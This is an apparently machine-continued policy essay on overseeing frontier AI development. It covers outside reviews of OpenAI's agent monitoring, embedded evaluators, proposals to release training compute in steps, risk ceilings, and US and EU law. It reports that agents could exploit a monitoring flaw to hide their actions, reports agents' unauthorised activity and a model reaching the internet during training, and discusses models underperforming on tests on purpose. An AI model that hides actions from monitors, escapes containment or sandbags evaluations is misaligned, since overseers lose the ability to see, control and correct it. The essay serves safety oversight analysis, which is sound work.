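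METR found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. It also estimated that the system was meant to cover between 75% and 94% of agents' activity for models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. If the monitors catch 95% of the misbehaviour in the activity they cover, and misbehaviour is spread evenly across all activity, they would catch 89% of it at 94% coverage and 71% at 75% coverage. An agent that learned which activity was unmonitored could misbehave there and be caught much less often.

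OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published in October. The public therefore has only the company's word that it fixed the flaws the independent review found, whereas the NASA engineers who approved SpaceX's milestones could watch the repaired rocket fly.

The review also had limits that matter for using such visits as a trigger. It covered the system as of 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full 61-page report, that the reviewers agreed to publish only a broad summary, and that OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The reviewers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. They expect future evaluations to be more open.

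#### The pledge to embed evaluators

On 12 September Anthropic committed to having independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each firm will do. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect this. METR will make two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

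These jobs are useful, and METR's is aimed at the run that most needs checking, but they fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which may well discourage employees from raising worries about a training run.

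OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme doesn't meet the September pledge. He points out that OpenAI instead presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement the company signed later that month.

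The publication terms are better than in the summer review. Apollo will publish two reports after a team of six has worked at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may report any refusal to confirm.

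By early December OpenAI had kept part of its pledge. It is less clear how far Anthropic had got with its own. OpenAI's assessors can embarrass the company, which may matter a good deal, but OpenAI still decides whether to continue a training run.

### Judging one's own evidence

Developers have a reasonable case for keeping that decision. They know the systems best, and the systems change from week to week. METR and Redwood needed three weeks to examine one monitoring system, and by the end OpenAI was replacing parts of it. The September pause lasted 11 days, and would have lasted about twice as long if a restart had required a similar outside review. The reviewers would also have needed access to code that rivals would want, and companies worry that evaluators will pass secrets to competitors.

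The labs also acted on some bad news in 2026. OpenAI stopped valuable work several times and shelved a product, although all it had promised investors was a corporate restructuring. Its own inquiry into the Hugging Face incident also found that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour that led to the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An outsider could hardly have discovered that without the company's help.

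As the title of that article suggests, though, there had been warning signs weeks earlier. People inside the company had the evidence and didn't act on it in time. The Cruise engineers knew about the dragging too. Knowing a system well doesn't help much when the same organisation loses by delaying, and OpenAI stands to lose customers and research time whenever it decides that the evidence is too weak to go ahead. If it decides wrongly, it also bears only part of the harm. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. None of those organisations had a say in whether the training should go ahead.

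California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and that the company puts growth ahead of safety. No court has tested those claims. A lawsuit can make a false pass more expensive for the developer, but it comes after the harm. A judge would also still need someone to explain what a careful company would have done.

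The strongest reason for doubt is that developers both write the conditions and judge whether they have met them. When Gavi suspected that a country had exaggerated how many children it had vaccinated, it could at least check the figure against a survey, because everyone agreed on what counted as a vaccinated child. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much evidence of alignment the largest run needed in August, or therefore whether it had enough. A company can also change a condition before it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

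Publishing the conditions before each run would remove some of that doubt with few drawbacks. OpenAI could state how many attempted escapes its defences must withstand, what share of activity its monitors must cover, and who has to sign off. It would sometimes set the wrong numbers and have to change them, but everyone would see the change. Outside assessors could then check whether the company had met its own standard, which is much easier than deciding from scratch whether a model is safe.

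OpenAI no longer defends leaving all this to the companies. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), writes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and asks Congress for mandatory national requirements on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. He also wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but he doesn't propose that a regulator decide how much computing power a developer may use next.

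## Proposals for a regulator to release training compute in steps

Several researchers have proposed what Lehane left out, a regulator that decides how much computing power a developer may use next. Belfield (2024) described an early version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each one, and eventually need approval, as they already do for rocket launches. The rules would apply only above a compute threshold, which was 10²⁶ operations at the time and would rise so that the rules covered only a few frontier models. Governments could refuse advanced chips to companies that didn't take part.

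No country releases training compute this way, so there is no record of waivers or missed targets. The case for it rests on arguments and mathematical models.

### A shared calendar

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a plan posted on an online forum, would put all frontier developers on the same timetable.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before 1 January | Companies register their planned training runs, including how they expect the model to behave and what would make them stop |
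| 1 January | The regulator raises the limit on the size of a training run |
| 30 June | Last day to submit a model for the first round of approvals |
| July to December | The regulator tests the models, and rivals get limited access to look for unsafe behaviour |
| 31 December | Models that behaved as expected and passed the tests can go on sale |

If no model of the new size passes, the regulator postpones the next increase until one does. Models two or three sizes behind the frontier need no oversight.

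The June deadline is meant to discourage racing. A company that finishes in February gets its approval on the same day as one that finishes in June, so it gains nothing by cutting corners to be first. A company about to miss the deadline would still have reason to hurry, because the regulator handles late submissions in the order they arrive.

The plan is meant to let researchers study each size of model before anyone trains the next, and it would give them access to approved models for a year. But if the limit rises every January, companies can start training larger models the day after the regulator approves the current ones, so the researchers' year would overlap with that training instead of preceding it. The plan does not specify how often the limit should rise. Waiting two years between increases would fix this problem but slow progress.

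The trigger for the next increase is also weak, because a single pass raises the limit for everyone. Suppose five companies submit unsafe models and each has a 10% chance of a false pass. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one model passes is 41%. Requiring two passes would cut the chance of a mistaken increase to 8%, but one slow company could then hold up the rest.

#### Better methods and later improvements

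A limit on operations doesn't limit what a developer can achieve with them. In a hypothetical example, the limit is 10²⁶ operations in the first year and quadruples every year. By the third year it is 1.6 × 10²⁷, and anyone can do a training run of 10²⁶ operations without oversight. If better methods also make each operation four times as productive every year, that unsupervised run produces a model about as capable as the largest one approved the year before.

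One reader worried that a company might find a method that needs 10 to 100 times less compute and use the resulting model internally without submitting it. The author accepted that the plan doesn't cover this. The author thought a regulator could count compute and run agreed tests, but doubted that it could recognise an important new algorithm.

Approval also covers only the model as it was in December. By June the developer may have given it new tools, more time to reason or further training. The author asks whether approval should extend to the way a model is used. If so, the regulator would have to review every substantial update, and a yearly calendar is far too slow for that. The plan also doesn't directly regulate dangerous behaviour during training. One of OpenAI's models reached the internet during training in September 2026, and a regulator that first tested it after the developer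 submitted it would have been too late.

#### Foreign developers and a regulator that says no

The author expects foreign companies to seek American approval, much as drug companies do, because they want American customers. Export controls on chips would put pressure on the rest. This may work for a company that trains a model to sell it, but a government that wants a model for its own intelligence services doesn't need access to the American market.

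The reader who worried about more efficient methods also predicted that the regulator would eventually impose a permanent pause, since any model close to superintelligence would be at least somewhat dangerous. The author replies that the regulator must keep to its schedule and that every model becomes exempt from regulation after two more increases, so the worst outcome is delay. This protects a single company that the regulator dislikes, but it doesn't help if the regulator rejects every model, because then the next increase never comes and no more models become exempt.

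### Four ways to slow a company down

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop tools to "pace" automated AI research. The signatories didn't say how the pacing should work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the most detailed answer so far, *How to pace the US frontier*, in August. The group spent less than a week on the paper and described it as tentative.

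| Option | Example | What auditors would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves outside customers | That nobody is using compute to improve models |
| Minimum shares | 70% of compute for customers, 25% for published safety research | What the chips are doing, and whether the company published the results |
| Lag | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Which uses of a model count as AI research |
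| Risk ceiling | No more than a 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself |

Existential risk here mainly means the chance that AI permanently takes control from humanity, possibly killing everyone. The AI Futures Project would begin with the simplest measure and move to harder ones as auditors gained experience, and it would choose either the minimum shares or the lag. The pause is a stopgap until one of the others is ready. It would be slightly imperfect, because people could still make existing models cheaper to run, and companies could stockpile training data beforehand.

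#### Minimum shares

Under the example figures, a company with 100,000 chips would use 70,000 to serve customers and 25,000 for safety research, leaving 5,000 for making models more capable. The company would keep its revenue but lose most of its ability to advance the state of the art.

The AI Futures Project suggests starting the safety share at about 5% rather than 25%. A share that small would do little harm if companies in effect spent all of it on capability research. The share would rise once the arrangement seemed to be producing real safety work, so the rule itself would be introduced in stages. During the trial, however, a company that met only the two minimums could put 25,000 chips into capability research, five times as many as under the final version. The customer share would have to start higher to prevent that.

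A fixed share of a company's compute also becomes a larger amount as the company grows. If the company doubled its chips every six months, 5% of its compute after a year would be 20,000 chips. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares, which deals with this problem if the measurements are good and the government acts on them promptly.

#### The lag

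A model that finished training on 1 January couldn't help with AI research until 1 October. The public could often use a model before its developer could use it to build the next one. The AI Futures Project also points out that people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development should expect to lose little from this rule, because they think the newest models don't add much.

One reader objected that it would be hard to say when training has ended. A developer that keeps updating a model could argue that today's version is still the same model as last winter's, so an auditor would need a rule for how much change makes a new model.

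#### The risk ceiling

Under the fourth option, several outside assessors would have the same access as employees. Each would estimate the risk a company will pose over the coming period, and the government would compare a weighted average of their estimates with the ceiling. The AI Futures Project considers this the best system if it works, since a company could stay under the ceiling by using a safer method or withdrawing a misbehaving model instead of just slowing down. It also thinks this option is the easiest for a hostile government to abuse, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased.

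The 1% limit comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The project assumes that going at full speed from AI that automates all coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an AI takeover. It also assumes that a risk ceiling could cut that chance to about 40%, spread over three companies. The project calls the resulting 1% limit enormously high, and notes that American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

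A monthly ceiling on risk doesn't cap the total risk. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together create a 42% chance of catastrophe. If the ceiling slowed them so that the same progress took 30 months, the permitted total would rise to 60%. A regulator could instead limit each company's risk over the whole period, but would then have to decide what to do with a company that reached its limit before it finished.

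### Waiting for a threshold

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is more doubtful about slowing AI down. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) call the term "pacing" vague and warn that a slowdown could delay new medicines and economic growth. They find decent evidence that AI is taking over more of AI research, but it is less clear whether this speeds up progress. Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had moved onto a faster trend, but independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

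They therefore propose a conditional version. The government would first identify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to serving customers, building new applications, or making models and society safer. Fist and colleagues don't think the current situation justifies this shift and don't ask anyone to commit to it in advance. They want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to write the guidelines now, with a budget of at least $84 million a year.

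The conditional version has a clear political advantage. People who expect an explosion in AI capabilities and people who don't can agree on the same threshold, because the second group expects never to reach it. But someone has to notice in time that AI has crossed it. Fist and colleagues consider a future in which jumps as large as Mythos happen every week. A threshold would be of little use then if each evaluation took a month. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project would start small trials immediately. It worries that AI may be well past the threshold by the time everyone agrees that AI has crossed it.

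### How much safety work a ceiling requires

A regulator might want to promise both that the risk will stay below a ceiling and that the delay won't let a foreign rival get ahead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks when it can keep both promises. The answer depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

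In Gan's model, a company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The danger at any moment is

hazard = (danger from the current model + danger from advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Knowledge gained on early models keeps protecting later ones. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

Gan takes most of his inputs from the AI Futures Project's worked example, including the 18 months and the 75%. The ceiling on the hazard is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% a month each. If there were no safety knowledge, the final model alone would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month.

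| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in hazard needed | 2.82 ÷ 0.0492 | 57-fold, or 5.8 halvings |
| Fastest possible halving | All compute on safety research | 2.9 months |
| Least time for all the safety work | 5.8 halvings at that rate | 17.2 months, before rounding |
| Time available | 18 months at full speed + 12 months' delay | 30 months |
| Lowest productivity at which both promises can hold | 17.2 ÷ 30 | 0.57 of the assumed value |

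The 12-month figure is the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up if American development stopped. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both guarantees, however the regulator arranges the pauses.

Even 0.57 isn't enough by itself, because it leaves no compute for developing the model. Gan proposes that the company first spend a year using all its compute for safety research, and develop the model afterwards. By then it has four times as many chips, so it can follow its original development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. This plan works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work.

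At 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Both figures depend on assumptions. The 75% is an input, and Gan chose the assumed productivity so that a 12-month pause would reduce the risk to 40%, another of the AI Futures Project's judgements. He also cites far lower estimates of the risk, including medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. Starting from a lower risk would shrink the 8% but leave the 0.57 unchanged, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

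The result also depends on early safety knowledge staying useful. If half of that knowledge stopped applying as models grew more capable, learning first would require more productive research than Gan assumes.

#### What the model implies for the other options

Slowing down doesn't always reduce risk in this model. If safety research achieves nothing, the extra months only prolong exposure to models that are already dangerous. In that case, the minimum shares raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a lag on research models raises it by 16.8. The lag does worse because it adds most of its delay near the end, when the models are most dangerous. Gan had to lengthen the lag to 21 months to make it comparable with the other rules, so the 16.8-point figure isn't a forecast for a nine-month lag.

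With fixed shares, the regulator knows roughly when each capability will arrive but not how dangerous it will be. With a ceiling, it controls the danger, but the date depends on productivity. At half the assumed productivity, the ceiling delays development by 25 months, and at a quarter, by 52 months. A regulator enforcing a strict ceiling could therefore be acting reasonably and still look much like the one that never approves anything.

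Under the safest plan, customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. The model leaves out the possibility that a company with no customers for 30 months might not survive to complete the plan. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least the assumed value, customers would lose only 4.1% under a gentler version, with the same 8% risk.

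A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), compares taking the compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from capability research leaves customers better off when that research uses more than about 64% of a company's compute. One frontier lab's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. For a company like that, the AI Futures Project is probably right to propose taking the compute mainly from research. A 70% minimum for customers would be a drastic change for that lab, which now spends at most 27% of its compute budget on them.

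### Speed limits that follow the evidence

Gan assumes that the company obeys the rule. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), studies a company that knows more than the regulator and cares less about harm to others. People can learn about a technology by using more of it, which may be irreversible, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. The regulator wants a rule that works well however the company learns.

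The best such rule is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps how far the company may scale up, based on what the regulator knows at that point. The company can choose any scale up to the cap without penalty but may never exceed it. The regulator sets the cap by working out how far it would scale up if it were running the technology itself.

The intuition behind the proof starts with a company that knows nothing the regulator doesn't. In that case, the regulator can't do better than choose the path itself. If the company does know more, it may choose to go slower than the cap. Society would welcome that caution. The company worries less about harm than society does, so anything that makes it hold back would worry society too. A tax would also slow the company, but would do no better than the cap in the worst case.

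Koh and Sanguanmoo's second result concerns the problem the IMF has with waivers, where a lender sets a condition and is later reluctant to enforce it. They show that, among the rules with the best worst-case guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one a regulator would never later want to replace. The speed limit doesn't depend on a threat the regulator would regret carrying out.

This supports raising a compute cap in steps, but not on a fixed schedule. The cap should stay where it is if a year's tests reveal a serious danger, and it can rise sooner if they are reassuring. But the theorems don't determine how high the cap should be. They cover a single company, so they leave out the race between developers, which causes much of the problem. They also assume that the regulator can see how far the company has scaled up and can stop it from going further.

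### Checking the figures

#### Counting compute

Auditors could inspect a company's records and interview staff, with protection for whistleblowers. But small errors in the largest category matter a great deal. If the research team were secretly using a tenth of the 70,000 chips supposedly serving customers, that would be 7,000 chips, more than the 5,000 the company may use for capability research.

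A company could get around a limit on training compute without falsifying its records, by selling computing time to a friendly firm that generates training data and sells the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. The second ban would also stop them from using customer conversations to fix harmful behaviour in their models, unless the rules made an exception.

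Technology may eventually help with some of this checking. The Institute for Progress describes devices that use a data centre's power consumption to identify the kind of work it is doing, and systems that rerun a small sample of the work to check it against the company's account. Unlike the chip licences discussed earlier, these tools would show what the chips had been used for. None is mature, and by one optimistic count barely 50 people in the world work on the problem. The Institute thinks the government could enforce limits at home without these tools, by threatening legal action. Enforcing limits between countries without them would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting data centres down.

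#### Telling safety work from capability work

A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful to paying customers. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability like this, and doubts that a regulator could separate the two. It proposes checking whether the company has published the work, which is much easier. A company that used its safety share for capability research would pay for all of the work and give the results to its rivals.

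Publication could hinder safety research, though. Safety researchers learn most from experiments on the company's newest models, but publishing the code could reveal how those models work, so the company might give its safety team older systems. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve some omissions, which brings back part of the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

#### Tests and estimates

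If a regulator ties compute to test results, a company has an incentive to train its model to underperform on AI research tasks and so avoid stricter limits. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on the same tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by having other AI systems search the company's research records for signs of deliberate underperformance. A model that recognises a test might also hold back without anyone having asked it to, in which case the records would contain nothing incriminating.

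A regulator enforcing a risk ceiling would rely on assessors' opinions of the risk. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 4%. With equal weights, the average is 1.6%, and the company fails a 1% ceiling. If the highest estimate gets a weight of only 10% and the other two share the rest equally, the average is 0.7% and the company passes. Using the same weights for every company, as the AI Futures Project proposes, prevents some favouritism. But the government still wouldn't know which assessor is right, and it couldn't judge them by their track record on a catastrophe that happens at most once.

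### What the law allows

The AI Futures Project says the US government could already require companies to slow down. Readers of its proposal disputed this. One pointed out that no federal statute mentions compute shares, training runs or limits on capability, so the president would have to stretch an older law. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct resources to national defence, but Congress wrote it to increase factory production, and using it to limit what data centres do would be new. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is another candidate, but the Supreme Court recently read it narrowly, ruling 6–3 that it doesn't authorise tariffs.

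The same reader estimated that a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress had passed emergency laws within days of the September 2001 attacks. These views come from anonymous commenters, and no court has ruled on the question. But a company ordered to stop training under either existing law would have a serious case against the order.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models used inside the company. Neither law makes a developer wait for approval before training a model. According to the Institute for Progress, neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and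 to send the Commerce Department regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

Auditors' position is no more secure. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic is voluntary, and another reader pointed out that a company could withdraw such access as soon as an audit threatened to delay training. Bank examiners don't have this problem because they have a legal right to enter.

The federal government can sometimes delay a model's release even without clear legal authority. The Institute for Progress refers to government restrictions on the deployment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A company that wants federal contracts has good reason to comply with an informal request, but informal pressure is less useful against a training run that officials don't know about.

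The European Union has clearer powers over release. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ operations of training compute, or when the developer knows it will, and must assess and reduce any serious risks. The developer doesn't need approval before selling the model. But since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate such models itself and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

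The Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission has no clear power to stop a training run. It could keep a finished model off the European market, but the developer could keep using that model internally to build the next one.
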